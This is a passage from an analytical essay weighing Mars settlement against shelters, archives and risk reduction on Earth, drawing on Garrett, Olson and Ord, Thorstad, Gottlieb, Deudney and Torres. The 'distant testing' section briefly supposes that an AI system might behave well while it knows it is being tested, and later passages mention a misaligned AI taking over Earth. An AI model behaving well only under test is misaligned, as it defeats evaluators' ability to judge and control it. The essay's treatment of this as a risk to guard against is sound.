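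Technologies other than AI could produce the same silence that Garrett explains with AI. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* supposes, in one example, that a million people or groups can each make a civilisation-ending pathogen and each have a one-in-a-billion chance per year of using it. The 2017 model then gives a yearly risk of about one in a thousand. Half of all civilisations fall silent within about 700 years, and after 56,000 years only one in 10²⁴ is still communicating.

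Garrett's later paper, *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025), offers another explanation for the silence. It replaces the lifetime *L* with the much shorter period during which our instruments could detect a civilisation's technology. Garrett assumes that a technology improves about a millionfold, or about 20 doublings, between becoming detectable from afar and becoming obsolete. If each doubling takes five years, the window lasts about 100 years, and the same formula again gives an *N* of about one. This time, the civilisations are still alive but have moved on to something we cannot detect. Garrett writes that this "transcendence filter" may explain the silence, which need not mean that civilisations are rare or destroy themselves.

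Garrett (2026), in *SETI's blind spot*, repeats the argument and puts the radio window below about 20 years where superintelligence drives progress. He allows that giant structures and automatic beacons could outlast this window, so a short radio phase cannot explain why astronomers see none of those. Still, Garrett has now obtained the same number for civilisations that AI destroys and for civilisations that AI makes undetectable, so astronomers cannot tell from the silence which of these happened.

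### What an empty universe implies about our own chances

Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, put the question more formally. In their model, a fraction *q* of civilisations at our stage go on to spread from galaxy to galaxy, and the rest die out or stay at home. They ask what we should believe about *q*, given that nobody has taken over our region.

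Their answer depends on the self-indication assumption, a rule for reasoning from the fact that one exists. It tells people to reason as if chance had picked them from everyone who might have existed. A theory on which twice as many people find themselves in our situation therefore becomes twice as credible. Expanding civilisations fill up space and leave no room for newcomers like us. If few of them expand, more civilisations like ours can arise, so the assumption favours a low *q*. Under broad conditions, the rule is to divide the credence in each value of *q* by *q* itself, then rescale so that the total is one:

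*P*(*q*) → *P*(*q*) / *q*

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that half of civilisations expand and that one in twenty do. Dividing the probability of each estimate by the share of civilisations that expand gives weights in the ratio 1 to 10, so the probability of the one-in-twenty estimate rises from 50 percent to about 91 percent. The average chance that a civilisation like ours will expand drops from 27.5 percent to about 9 percent.

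A search of the sky then doesn't change this estimate, whether or not it finds anyone. It can only measure the number of expanding civilisations, which is the number of civilisations like ours multiplied by *q*. Nobody knows the number of civilisations like ours to within many orders of magnitude, so an empty sky could just as easily mean that civilisations are rare as that they fail. A search does change the estimate of how fast anyone can travel between galaxies. On Olson and Ord's calculation, then, the pessimism about survival comes from our own existence and the assumption, not from an empty sky.

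The calculation also doesn't single out AI. If civilisations must pass several independent hurdles, it lowers the estimated chance of passing each one in the same way, and one of those hurdles may be wanting to expand. Olson and Ord acknowledge reasons to doubt the self-indication assumption and propose a way to test it. The assumption also implies that very fast spacecraft will prove impractical, so if engineers find them easy to build, the warning about survival loses its support too.

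*SIA says AI is no big threat*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reaches a more optimistic conclusion from the same assumption. A hostile AI that took over the reachable universe would itself be an expanding civilisation, so the assumption makes that outcome less likely too. The title overstates the argument, which does not cover an AI that kills everyone but does not expand.

Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, assume instead that people should reason as if they were picked from everyone who actually exists. If every possible fraction of long-lived civilisations is equally likely beforehand, and those civilisations have a million times as many people as short-lived ones, our chance of lasting falls from 50 percent to about 7 percent. In their model, adopting the self-indication assumption would remove this drop entirely, because long-lived civilisations do not prevent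 new ones from arising. The three physicists disagree about whether to accept that assumption. Because the results depend so heavily on the choice of assumption and model, they are a poor basis for deciding how much to spend on Mars.

### Redundancy, learning and distant testing

Garrett's three benefits do not depend on his astronomy, and a reader could accept any one of them without the others.

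A second settlement would protect against AI if the catastrophe were local. A war between military AIs on Earth might stay local, as might an engineered virus if the voyage worked as a quarantine. If half of Ord's 10 percent risk from AI came from local catastrophes, an equally robust second world would cut the total risk from AI to a little over 5 percent. That is a bigger reduction than keeping out every engineered disease would achieve. The estimate assumes that failures on the two worlds are independent, but settlers with good computers could build the same kind of AI as people on Earth and fail in the same way.

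The settlement also has to become self-sufficient before superintelligence arrives, and Garrett's dates suggest that it will not. If superintelligence is a few decades away and self-sufficiency takes a century, spending more on rockets is unlikely to close the gap. Delaying superintelligence would help more, and Garrett calls for regulation, though he fears it may be impossible. He also expects AI to be a key tool for settling space, so delaying AI could delay the settlement too. AI may leave Earth before the settlers do. Ivliev notes that in June 2026 SpaceX unveiled a satellite that would serve as an orbital data centre, ahead of a planned application to launch up to a million of them.

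Learning from another world's failure would reduce the chance of repeating it, but "immediately" is optimistic. In January 1954 a Comet, the first jet airliner, broke up near the island of Elba. Engineers guessed at the cause and made dozens of changes, and flights resumed in March. Another Comet broke up about two weeks later. Investigators established that the cause was metal fatigue only after they had recovered wreckage from the sea and tested a whole fuselage in a water tank. Settlers on Mars would have no wreckage to examine and possibly nobody on Earth to ask. They might learn only that something had gone terribly wrong after people switched on a certain kind of system. That would still be valuable if they had not yet built one and could agree not to, but it would come too late if their air supply already depended on a copy of it.

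Distant testing is the least convincing of the three. People would run such a test to decide whether to use a system on Earth, so the outpost would have to send something back. If it sent the system itself, or software or designs the system had produced, any hidden danger would come too, and the distance would not protect Earth. The outpost could instead send only a verdict of safe or unsafe, which would be much harder to exploit. But a system that understood it was being tested might behave well until the test ended, and people on Earth would then build it themselves. A system that did no harm in a town of a few thousand might also behave differently with access to Earth's factories, laboratories and billions of people.

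A sealed laboratory on Earth could cut off communications just as completely, for far less money. Mars would have an advantage if something physical escaped, such as a pathogen or self-copying machines, because whatever escaped would have to cross space to reach Earth. But an outpost that might be lost in an experiment cannot also serve as humanity's refuge. A small crew of volunteers or a robotic station on the far side of the Moon could run the tests without families or farms, so even people persuaded by the case for distant testing have little reason to build a self-sufficient settlement for it.

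## The case for reducing the risk on Earth first

Testing AI in isolation is one of several jobs that people could do on Earth for far less than on Mars, and sceptics of settlement say that keeping survivors alive is another. They add that preventing a disaster is better than surviving one, because prevention also saves the eight billion people whom a settlement would leave behind. Sceptics can argue that a limited budget for survival would do more good on Earth and still accept that settlement has some use.

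Prevention has gone furthest with asteroids. Astronomers have found roughly 95 percent of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre, and none of those will hit Earth in the next hundred years. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid called Dimorphos and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about 33 minutes. The mission cost about $325 million, and the same technique might protect everybody on Earth. Nobody has yet shown comparable success against engineered disease or misaligned AI, which Ord rates as far more dangerous than asteroids, so sceptics of settlement also need a plan for the disasters that prevention fails to stop.

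### Shelters and what they would cost

A shelter is a place on Earth stocked and staffed so that some people survive a global disaster. Its great advantage over a Mars settlement is that people need to stay inside only until they can go out and farm again, whereas settlers on Mars would have to keep their machines running forever. Even after an asteroid about ten kilometres wide hit what is now Mexico 66 million years ago and about three quarters of all species died out, Earth still had breathable air, oceans and its full gravity, none of which Mars has.

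In climate models of a nuclear winter, most of the soot clears within about ten years. Hanson, who named the Great Filter, suggested in 2008 that about a hundred survivors might be enough to start again. A diet of grain, beans and oil weighs about 0.6 kilograms per person per day, so a hundred people would need about 220 tonnes of food for ten years. At $1,000 a tonne, the food would cost about $220,000, plus the cost of vitamins and of replacing stores as they age.

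Launching the same food would cost far more. Gottlieb (2022), in *Discounting, Buck-Passing, and Existential Risk Mitigation*, puts the 2018 price of reaching low Earth orbit on SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket at $2,720 a kilogram. At that price, launching the food would cost about $600 million, which covers only the trip to an orbit a few hundred kilometres up. Even at $10 a kilogram, SpaceX's long-term hope for its Starship rocket, the launch would cost ten times as much as the food.

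Most of the money for a shelter would go on digging, power and wages. Keeping a hundred people in it at all times, on $200,000 a year each, would cost $20 million a year in wages. NASA spends about $3 billion a year on the International Space Station, which has seven residents. These figures are rough, and a real shelter would need doctors, spare parts and a reliable source of energy, but the gap is so wide that better estimates are unlikely to close it.

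Seth Baum, David Denkenberger and Jacob Haqq-Misra compared shelters on Earth with shelters in space in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (2015). Gottlieb reports that their main argument for staying on Earth is cost. They concluded that if reducing the risk of global catastrophe is the only goal, "extraterrestrial refuges are unlikely to be advantageous". This does not rule out shelters in space for someone who also wants the science or the adventure.

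Some shelters would need little building. In 2017 Alexey Turchin and Brian Patrick Green proposed adapting nuclear submarines, which make their own oxygen and fresh water and can keep their crews away from infected people. An American Ohio-class submarine carries about 155 people and usually patrols for about 77 days. The reactor can run for many years, so food limits how long a submarine can stay at sea. To outlast a nuclear winter, it would have to carry much more food or collect supplies stored on a remote coast. A new American attack submarine costs more than $4 billion, but navies already have dozens of nuclear submarines, and converting an old one would cost less than building a new one.

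Turchin and Green also studied islands, which keep out disease well but are exposed to tsunamis and to infections that birds carry. During the 1918 influenza pandemic, the governor of American Samoa turned ships away, and nobody there died of the disease. In Western Samoa, less than 100 kilometres away, a steamer from New Zealand landed infected passengers, and more than a fifth of the population died. Whole countries could also isolate themselves. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson ranked island nations as refuges and put Australia and New Zealand near the top for both pandemics and nuclear winter. Together the two countries have more than 30 million people, thirty times the population that Gottlieb thinks a Martian colony would need.

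Isolation on Earth can also fail through small lapses. Antarctica stayed free of Covid-19 until December 2020, when 36 people at a Chilean base tested positive after a supply ship had visited. A shelter that admits people once a pandemic has started may let the disease in with them. To guard against a pathogen that spreads before anyone notices it, some people would have to live inside all the time, and each new crew would have to spend months in quarantine before entering. A Mars settlement would need the same discipline, but there the two-year wait between launch windows would enforce it.

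The philosopher Nick Beckstead argued in 2015 that a purpose-built shelter would make the difference only in a narrow range of disasters. If a disaster is mild enough, some people will survive anyway, because the world already has submarine crews, people in government bunkers and isolated peoples. If it is bad enough to reach and kill all of them, it will probably kill the people in the new shelter too. A shelter matters only between these two cases, or if the other survivors could not rebuild and the people in the shelter could.

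His objection applies just as strongly to settlement. A town on Mars makes no difference to whether humanity survives if a few thousand people on Earth survive and recover without it. So the hazards that justify settling Mars have to be worse than the ones people usually have in mind. They have to kill submarine crews and islanders as well as people in cities, while sparing the settlers.

Supporters of settlement reply to the cost comparison that settlement and shelters probably do not compete for the same money. Governments spent about $135 billion on space in 2024, according to the consultancy Novaspace, while hardly anyone spends money on shelters meant to outlast a global disaster. Switzerland has shelter places for its whole population, but it planned them for days or weeks of war. If Musk gave up on Mars, he probably would not spend the money on shelters, so any safety gained from a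 settlement he builds for other reasons would not reduce their funding.

This argument is a fair defence of letting Musk carry on, but it doesn't help someone decide where to give the next $10 million. That sum would hardly affect a settlement programme, but so few people are working on shelters that it could pay for the first serious design of one. Most of the money now going to space also has nothing to do with settlement, and more than half of government space spending in 2024 was military.

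### Disasters that would outlast a shelter

Gottlieb objects that shelters on Earth do not protect against everything, such as a massive asteroid impact, and he doubts that a shelter on Earth would work better than one in space against any threat. Whether he is right about asteroids depends on their size. A ten-kilometre object would darken the sky for years, but people in well-stocked underground shelters far from the impact could probably wait that out. An object several hundred kilometres wide could boil the oceans, and no shelter on Earth would help, but nothing that large crosses Earth's orbit today.

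A strangelet that consumed Earth would consume the shelters too, and the brightening Sun will eventually make Earth uninhabitable. A settlement far enough away would survive either, but a strangelet disaster is very unlikely, and there is plenty of time to build a settlement before the Sun becomes a threat.

Some man-made disasters could be worse for shelters. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, organisms built from molecules that are mirror images of those in ordinary life. The immune systems of people, animals and plants might not recognise them, and few natural predators could digest them. If they spread through the soil and the sea, people in a shelter would have to stay sealed inside, perhaps permanently, and grow their own food. They would live much like settlers on Mars, with easier access to water, metals and replacement parts but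 with mirror bacteria outside. Mars would have no mirror bacteria unless a ship brought them, and they could not grow outside in the cold, thin air.

An enemy searching for survivors would also defeat most shelters. A government trying to kill everyone, or a misaligned AI that had taken over Earth, could find a bunker by its heat or exhaust and wait for the people inside to run out of supplies. Mars would be harder to reach, but settlers there would be much easier to find because they would have to release heat on a planet with no other towns.

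The case for settlement is stronger for disasters that nobody has foreseen. Planners stock a shelter for particular dangers, such as darkness or infection, and may misjudge how long they will last. A self-sufficient town on another planet does not depend on such guesses, but it helps only if the disaster is confined to Earth. Planners could also build several different kinds of shelter, some underground and some at sea, for the price of a few launches.

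Settlements and long-lasting shelters also share much of their technology. Both need machines that recycle air and water for decades, food that grows without sunlight, and workshops that can repair everything else. Research for Mars could therefore improve shelters, which is probably the most useful thing a space programme could do for people's safety in the next few decades. People should also live in a sealed town for years on Earth, where they can open the door if it fails, before a thousand lives depend on one on Mars. A sensible settlement programme would therefore build something very like a shelter early on.

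### Copies of human knowledge

Some people would send knowledge into space ahead of settlers, or instead of them. In *A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity* (2022), Carson Ezell, Alexandre Lazarian and Abraham Loeb proposed a data store on the surface of the Moon. People on Earth would update it by laser link, so it would also record the events leading up to a disaster. Ezell and his colleagues argue that lasers and storage devices are already good enough. They intended the store to help early space settlers rebuild civilisation after a collapse on Earth, so it would supplement a settlement, not replace it.

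Musk proposed storing copies of human knowledge off Earth when the journalist Liel Leibovitz interviewed him for the first episode of *God Coded*, a series from the American magazine Tablet. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most* dates the episode to 1 December 2026. News reports disagree about how much he explained. Infobae's *Elon Musk propone guardar el conocimiento humano en la Luna y Marte* (2026) describes a plan to engrave text and diagrams on stone with lasers, so that people could read them without electricity. Clubic's *Elon Musk veut créer une "sauvegarde" du savoir humain sur la Lune* reports that he gave no details of how to store the information. El Cronista's *Elon Musk quiere construir una “biblioteca” fuera de la Tierra* quotes him only as speaking of preserving it "de alguna manera" (somehow). According to Infobae, SpaceX has announced no mission, budget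 or date for the proposal.

Small archives have already left Earth. The car that SpaceX launched towards the orbit of Mars in 2018 carries Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, engraved on glass. In the novel, scholars on a remote planet preserve knowledge to shorten a dark age, and Musk told Leibovitz that it had influenced him, Entrevue reports. In 2019 the Arch Mission Foundation, an American non-profit, sent a library of about 30 million pages on thin nickel discs aboard the Israeli lander Beresheet, which crashed on the Moon. The library weighed about 100 grams. Astrobotic, an American company that delivers cargo to the Moon, has advertised a price of $1.2 million a kilogram, so sending another library of that weight would cost around $120,000, far less than a settlement.

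Using the archive would be much harder than sending it to the Moon. Survivors would have to know that it existed and where it was, perhaps after several generations. They would also have to reach it, and by the time they could fly to the Moon and back, they would already have recovered most of the useful knowledge it held. A transmitter on the Moon could send the contents to Earth instead, but it would have to work for decades or centuries without repairs, and somebody on Earth would need a suitable receiver.

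Next, the survivors would have to read it. Infobae points out that digital files need compatible machines, power and people who can operate them. Engraved pages need only a microscope and a reader who understands the language. Someone would also have to choose the contents and put them in a useful order. A person trying to make antibiotics in a ruined town would want a short account of which mould to grow, how to purify the drug and how to make the equipment, rather than 30 million pages.

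Even good instructions often leave out what skilled workers know. In the 2000s the United States needed to make more of a secret material called Fogbank for its nuclear warheads. It had made the material in the 1980s but kept few records, and most of the people who knew the process had retired. Engineers built a new plant and followed the records they had, but the product did not work properly. They eventually discovered that the old material had depended on an impurity that the new process removed. The original workers had not known the impurity was important. People recovering from a collapse would have to solve such problems without the resources of a rich country.

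Musk's own example supports the same conclusion. He says that after the fall of Rome people forgot how to build aqueducts and Europe spent 500 years "stuck in the mud", in Entrevue's translation. Clubic accepts that western Europe lost some skills but notes that innovation did not stop. Some books also survived, including a treatise by the Roman architect Vitruvius that explained how to make concrete and bring water to a city. Monks were copying it in the ninth century, so Europeans had the instructions for centuries before they again built waterworks on the Roman scale. They lacked the large cities, taxes and organised labour that had made such works worthwhile, and an archive on the Moon would not have supplied any of those.

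Archives on Earth are easier to reach than one on the Moon, since survivors could walk or sail to them. The Arctic World Archive has kept data on long-lasting film in an old coal mine on the Norwegian island of Spitsbergen since 2017, and the Memory of Mankind project stores printed ceramic tablets in an Austrian salt mine. Hundreds of copies of a practical handbook, spread among libraries and farms, would probably help a recovery more than one perfect copy on the Moon. The lunar copy has a clear advantage if somebody tries to destroy every record, as a future dictatorship might, because the Moon is much harder to search than a salt mine. For that purpose alone, $120,000 seems reasonable.

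### What a safer century is worth

Shelters, archives and settlements compete for funding with hospitals, schools and help for the poor. Many people who work on existential risk think reducing that risk should usually take priority, because extinction would cost humanity an immense future. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, the philosopher Thorstad (2022) challenges this view with a simple model, taken from Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, that has an uncomfortable result for people who think the world is very dangerous.

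Suppose each future century is worth the same amount, *v*, and each carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving two is (1 − *r*)², and so on. Adding up the value of every century, weighted by the chance of getting through it, gives:

value of the future = *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If the risk of extinction stays at 20 percent a century, the expected future is only four centuries long, compared with 999 centuries at a risk of 0.1 percent. A person who thinks extinction is likely should therefore expect a short future, which is worth less effort to protect.

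Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*. Surviving it is worth *v*/*r*, which is the value of this century plus everything expected after it. Multiplying the two gives *f* × *v*, which does not depend on *r*. Halving the risk is therefore worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20 percent to 10 percent or from 2 percent to 1 percent. Even removing this century's risk completely is worth only one extra century. That is a great deal, but far less than the astronomical values that people often use to justify work on existential risk.

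Supporters of settlement may reply that later centuries will be worth more, because a larger population will have spread to new worlds. Thorstad allows for this, but the growth adds little value when the risk is high, because humanity probably will not survive long enough for much of it to happen. If the value of a century grows with the square of its number, the tenth century from now is worth a hundred times the present one. A 10 percent cut in this century's risk is then worth only 4.5 present centuries if the risk is 20 percent per century, but almost 50,000 if it is 0.2 percent.

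Reducing risk now has enormous value only if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote of a "time of perils" that a young technological civilisation has to pass through. In Thorstad's version, existential risk is high now but will fall very low if humanity gets through the next few centuries. The table gives his results, in centuries of human life, for a 10 percent cut in this century's risk, assuming the risk is 20 percent a century during the perilous period.

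| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

The value is high only in the lower left of the table, where the danger passes soon and the later risk is tiny. If the danger lasts 20 centuries, people will probably not survive to reach the safer period that follows.

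Space settlement is one way people have hoped to reach that safety, and it would be very valuable if it worked. Suppose the risk stayed at 20 percent a century for two more centuries and settlement then permanently cut it to 0.1 percent. By Thorstad's formula, the expected future would grow from 4 centuries to about 640.

Thorstad doubts that settlement would do this. He accepts that it could greatly reduce natural risks, but Ord puts those at about one in ten thousand a century, compared with one in six for all existential risks. Most of the rest comes from AI and engineered disease. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a superintelligence that controlled all life on Earth would be held up by "a few stubborn Martian colonists", or that people able to kill everyone on Earth with a pathogen could not get it to another planet. He grants that settlements around many stars might have years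 to prepare for a threat spreading from one to another, but he expects settlement on that scale to take many millennia.

If Ord's risk estimates held in every century, a second world would lengthen the expected future from about 6.5 centuries to 8.9 with quarantine that always kept out engineered disease, and to 6.7 with quarantine that never did. An extra 2.4 centuries of human life is a large benefit by any ordinary standard, but it is far less than 640.

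These numbers depend on AI remaining as dangerous in every later century as Ord thinks it is in this one, and there are reasons to doubt that it will. People might learn to build superintelligence safely, or one well-designed system might help them manage every other danger. Thorstad mentions the second possibility but sets it aside as too large a subject for his paper. He also considers whether humanity will grow wiser, but finds little detailed argument that it will. Finally, he examines the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that richer societies will spend more on safety. Thorstad thinks this is the best of the three routes to safety he mentions, but objects that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of the danger, when most of the danger comes from new technology.

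A reader who accepts all of Thorstad's doubts can still give the time of perils some chance of being real. Suppose that chance is 1 percent, with two perilous centuries and a later risk of 0.01 percent per century. A 10 percent cut in today's risk is then worth at least 1.6 centuries on average, sixteen times its value if the danger never passes. An unlikely but very long future can dominate the calculation, and people disagree about whether to let such small probabilities decide how they spend their money. The argument applies to settlement only if a town becomes self-sufficient early enough to help humanity through the perilous period.

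The model does not in itself favour Earth over Mars, and Thorstad's argument reduces the value of a shelter as much as that of a settlement. The model also gives some support to projects that last. With a risk of 20 percent a century, cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth about 0.56 of a century, more than five times as much as the same cut in a single century. A settlement might last that long without anyone on Earth paying for it, while a shelter needs someone to keep restocking it. But there is a case for spending public money on measures that also help people now alive, such as better vaccines, whatever the value of the distant future. A settlement does very little for people on Earth.

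### Why each generation leaves the work to the next

Gottlieb supports settlement and thinks people have a duty to protect the future, but in his 2022 paper he argues that they probably won't fulfill that duty by settling space. He assumes a colony of a million people, because a smaller one might always be close to collapse. He cites an estimate, from a study of Martian farming, that such a colony would need at least a hundred years to learn to feed itself. At least five generations would work on the project before it could protect humanity from extinction, and most of those who paid for it would be dead by then.

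People tend to give less weight to benefits that come later, which economists call discounting. Gottlieb calculates that at a rate of 5 percent a year, well-being a hundred years from now counts for only 0.76 percent as much as well-being today. He thinks it is almost certainly wrong to discount people's lives merely because they come later, but he is concerned here with what people actually do. In a telephone survey that Maureen Cropper and two colleagues published in 1992, people treated saving one life today as equal to saving 45 lives in a hundred years. Another study found ratios of up to 243 to 1. Over a century, these ratios correspond to annual discount rates of about 3.9 and 5.6 percent.

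The wording of the question strongly affects the answers. When Shane Frederick asked people to fill in how many future lives would equal a given number of present ones, the typical answer was only about 3.2 to 1, or 1.2 percent a year. Frederick suspects that the earlier surveys steered people toward discounting, because they wondered why anyone would offer a choice between fewer lives now and more lives later unless the later ones counted for less. Gottlieb replies that people may care less about future strangers because they are strangers, not because they live far in the future. Either way, people give the colonists' lives less weight, but the evidence for a very steep discount is weaker than the higher figures suggest.

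Few people share Parfit's view of extinction. When Stefan Schubert and two colleagues presented his three cases to the public, most participants ranked peace as best and extinction as worst, but only about 23.5 percent of those who did so agreed with him about which difference was greater. Most voters therefore do not attach special importance to extinction, the outcome that settlement is meant to prevent.

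Gottlieb's second obstacle is what he calls buck-passing. Protection against extinction benefits every country, whoever pays for it. The United States has about 4.5 percent of the world's people, so if it paid for the whole project, more than 95 percent of the benefit to people now alive would go to foreigners. Each country would prefer another to pay. Countries can at least bargain over who pays, but future generations cannot bargain with the present one, so each generation has a reason to leave the work to the next.

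Promoting settlement for its other benefits would not necessarily solve this problem. Advocates of a lunar base, for example, talk of mining helium-3, a possible fuel for fusion reactors. Gottlieb points out that a mine would need robots and perhaps a small crew, but not a city. Once the mine was making money, its owners would still have to decide whether to spend the profits on more mining equipment or on a colony that might protect people in a century. The same problem applies to the money already going into space. Investors will pay for rockets and satellites, but they have little reason to fund a town that can make its own microchips and medicines as long as Earth can supply both more cheaply.

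The Apollo programme is weak evidence that democracies can sustain a project like space settlement. NASA's share of American federal spending reached 4.4 percent in 1966 but had fallen to 0.5 percent by 2018. In a 1972 survey, as the Moon landings ended, more than 60 percent of respondents thought the country was spending too much on space. Gottlieb concludes that Apollo was about beating the Soviet Union, and that interest faded once the Americans had won. The programme also took little more than a decade, so the politicians who started it could hope to see the result.

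Discounting and buck-passing hold back shelters too, because everyone shares the benefit and nobody wants to pay for it. But a government could finish a shelter within a few years, and it would protect people who are alive and voting. At a 5 percent discount rate, protection that begins in five years keeps 78 percent of its value, while protection that begins in a hundred years keeps less than 1 percent. A sceptic who thinks such discounting is immoral can still conclude that a shelter is much more likely to get built than a space settlement.

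Gottlieb's argument is about democracies, but a rich founder like Musk can spend his fortune on Mars whatever the public thinks. Still, a project that needs at least a hundred years will outlast any founder, and his successors may want something else. To represent the distant future more consistently, Gottlieb borrows two ideas from the philosophers Tyler John and William MacAskill. One is a citizens' assembly whose only job is to advise on the interests of future generations. The other, more radical, is a second legislative chamber that would represent those generations and whose approval new laws would need. Either body would still have to choose between Mars, shelters and preventing pandemics.

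## The case that settlement adds dangers

People who would rather fund shelters or vaccines consider space settlement poor value. Other critics would oppose it even if it cost nothing, because they expect it to create dangers that people on a single planet do not face. Within the solar system, they mainly fear war between worlds. If settlement spreads to other stars, they fear that each new settlement would be another place where someone could start a disaster that kills everyone everywhere.

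Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, counts the political scientist Daniel Deudney, the philosopher Émile Torres and the ethicist Marko Kovic among these pessimists, who worry about vast suffering as well as extinction. He cites a calculation by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that the expected number of future people is 10¹⁵ if humanity has even a 1 percent chance of lasting as long as Earth stays habitable, with ten billion people in each century. That is a strong reason to protect the future if most of those people would live well. But someone who expects war or cruel rulers to make most of their lives miserable can accept the whole insurance argument and still oppose settlement, because helping humanity spread could be worse than letting it end.

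### Asteroids and lasers as weapons

Deudney makes the case against settlement in his book *Dark Skies* (2020). He argues, among other things, that a spacecraft that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro had raised the same worry in 1994. A rock one kilometre wide, arriving at 20 kilometres a second, would release about 60,000 megatons of energy, more than ten times the combined yield of all the world's nuclear weapons.

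The argument is powerful because asteroids big enough to cause extinction hit Earth naturally only about once in 100 million years. If more people learned to move asteroids, and this created a one-in-a-million chance per year that somebody would aim one that large at Earth, the danger from such impacts would rise about a hundredfold. Governments on Earth may acquire the same ability, but unlike settlers elsewhere, they would be aiming at their own home.

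Aiming an asteroid at Earth is much harder than deflecting one, though. Ten years before a collision, changing an asteroid's speed by about 7 millimetres a second is enough to make it miss Earth. An attacker who chose an asteroid due to pass at the Moon's distance would need a change about sixty times as large. For a kilometre-wide rock, that is roughly 40,000 times the push that NASA gave Dimorphos. Nuclear explosives could push harder than a small spacecraft, but astronomers would have years to notice the new orbit, and defenders could make the asteroid miss with a far smaller push. Earth could therefore probably counter such an attack while it had better telescopes and more rockets than the attacker. The danger would be greater if miners routinely moved asteroids around the solar system, because a hostile change of course might then be mistaken for ordinary traffic.

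Deudney also fears beam weapons. In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, the political scientist Matthew Rendall quotes his argument that giant lasers might strike across the inner solar system about as quickly as ballistic missiles strike between continents. He is right about the timing, since a missile takes around half an hour and light reaches Mars in less. Deudney concedes that the outer solar system is too large for beams to arrive so quickly.

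Rendall asked his readers whether such weapons were feasible at interstellar distances. One estimated that a laser's useful range against anything able to react is about one light-second, a little less than the distance to the Moon. The range is limited because a gunner sees only where the target was. When Mars is closest to Earth, the picture of a target there is three minutes old, and the beam needs three more minutes to arrive. In those six minutes, a ship accelerating at a hundredth of Earth's gravity would move about six kilometres.

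A town can't dodge a laser, and anyone can calculate where a planet will be in three minutes. The obstacle to hitting a town is that beams spread. An infrared laser with a ten-metre mirror would light up a patch of Mars about 13 kilometres wide, and narrowing the patch to about 130 metres would take a mirror a kilometre across. Rivals would see a mirror that size under construction and could attack it, as the same reader pointed out, or they could protect important targets with much smaller mirrors of their own. Martian settlers would also probably live underground to avoid radiation. Their greenhouses and solar panels would be easier to hit, and losing them could starve the town even if its living quarters were undamaged.

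### Fear without a common government

Torres argued in the journal *Futures* in 2018 that people should delay settling space for as long as possible. The philosopher John Danaher, in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018), reduces the argument to two premises: peace between worlds would require a common authority strong enough to enforce it, and nobody could build one. If both are true, settlers cannot rule out a catastrophic war.

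The reasoning comes from the seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people without a government would fight over scarce goods, out of fear, and for reputation. Between worlds, fear may be the most troublesome motive, because it can start a war that neither side wants. Suppose people on Earth and Mars both prefer peace, but neither side is sure that the other does. The Martians build weapons to protect themselves. People on Earth cannot tell whether the weapons are for defence, so they build more of their own, which seems to confirm the Martians' fears.

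Torres gives three reasons why no authority could stop this. Settlers would evolve, or redesign themselves, into different species with different emotions. Messages would take too long for shared institutions to work. And future weapons would be so destructive that threats of retaliation could not keep the peace.

Settlements probably don't need a common authority to keep the peace, since states on Earth have none above them and most are at peace with each other most of the time. Some scholars credit democracy for this and others credit trade. Torres answers that settlements might be neither democratic nor trading partners. That shows only that peace between them could fail, as it can on Earth. The United States and the Soviet Union had different forms of government and traded little, yet they avoided fighting each other directly for more than forty years.

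Slow messages are also a weak reason to expect war within the solar system. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Moscow. A leader on Earth could send a question to Mars and get an answer within 45 minutes, even when the planets are farthest apart. Ćirković makes a similar point in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, his reply to Torres. He compares delays of years or decades with those that ancient empires managed, and he thinks only delays of thousands of years or more would have the effects Torres describes. He calls the suggestion that a Mars colony would lead to new species and deadly conflict "unsupported, counterintuitive, and, frankly, naïve".

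Ćirković also argues that aggression and territorial feeling are products of natural selection, so beings who were no longer biological, such as minds running as software, would probably not inherit them. He concedes that they might still disagree about goals and ideologies, but he wants Torres to show that such disagreements would lead to war. This may be a fair demand about the distant future, but it offers little reassurance about Mars, because the first few generations of settlers will be ordinary people, as prone to aggression as anyone else.

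Ćirković is more persuasive about diversity. If differences between people lead to war, they should be at least as dangerous on Earth, where people may also redesign their bodies and minds and can reach their enemies far more easily. He points out that the worst atrocities in history came from attempts to force everyone to be alike, and he finds the idea of suppressing differences for the sake of peace repugnant. Torres could reply that the danger comes from differences between groups that no shared government restrains, and that people on Earth can at least build such governments. But then the case against settlement rests on the weakness of government between worlds, and the differences add little to it.

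Danaher, by contrast, thinks distance makes conflict less likely. Groups that share no resources and hardly communicate have little to fight about, and he asks why anyone should care what neighbours 200 light-years away are doing. He also distrusts arguments that treat a remote possibility as grounds for drastic action. He suggests that people who reason this way are the ones most likely to attack a neighbour because of something it might do.

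Rendall agrees that distance would make war difficult and very likely pointless. He observes that Bolivia and Bhutan do not fight, presumably because they have almost nothing to do with each other. One explanation for why South American states have fought few wars with each other is that barriers such as the Amazon make it hard to attack a neighbour and also remove reasons to. Deudney had expected such an objection and wrote that until ships become much faster, "solar space will be like the Polynesian diaspora—with hydrogen bombs". Rendall answers that a bomb matters only if somebody can deliver it, and that a slow delivery gives the target time to prepare.

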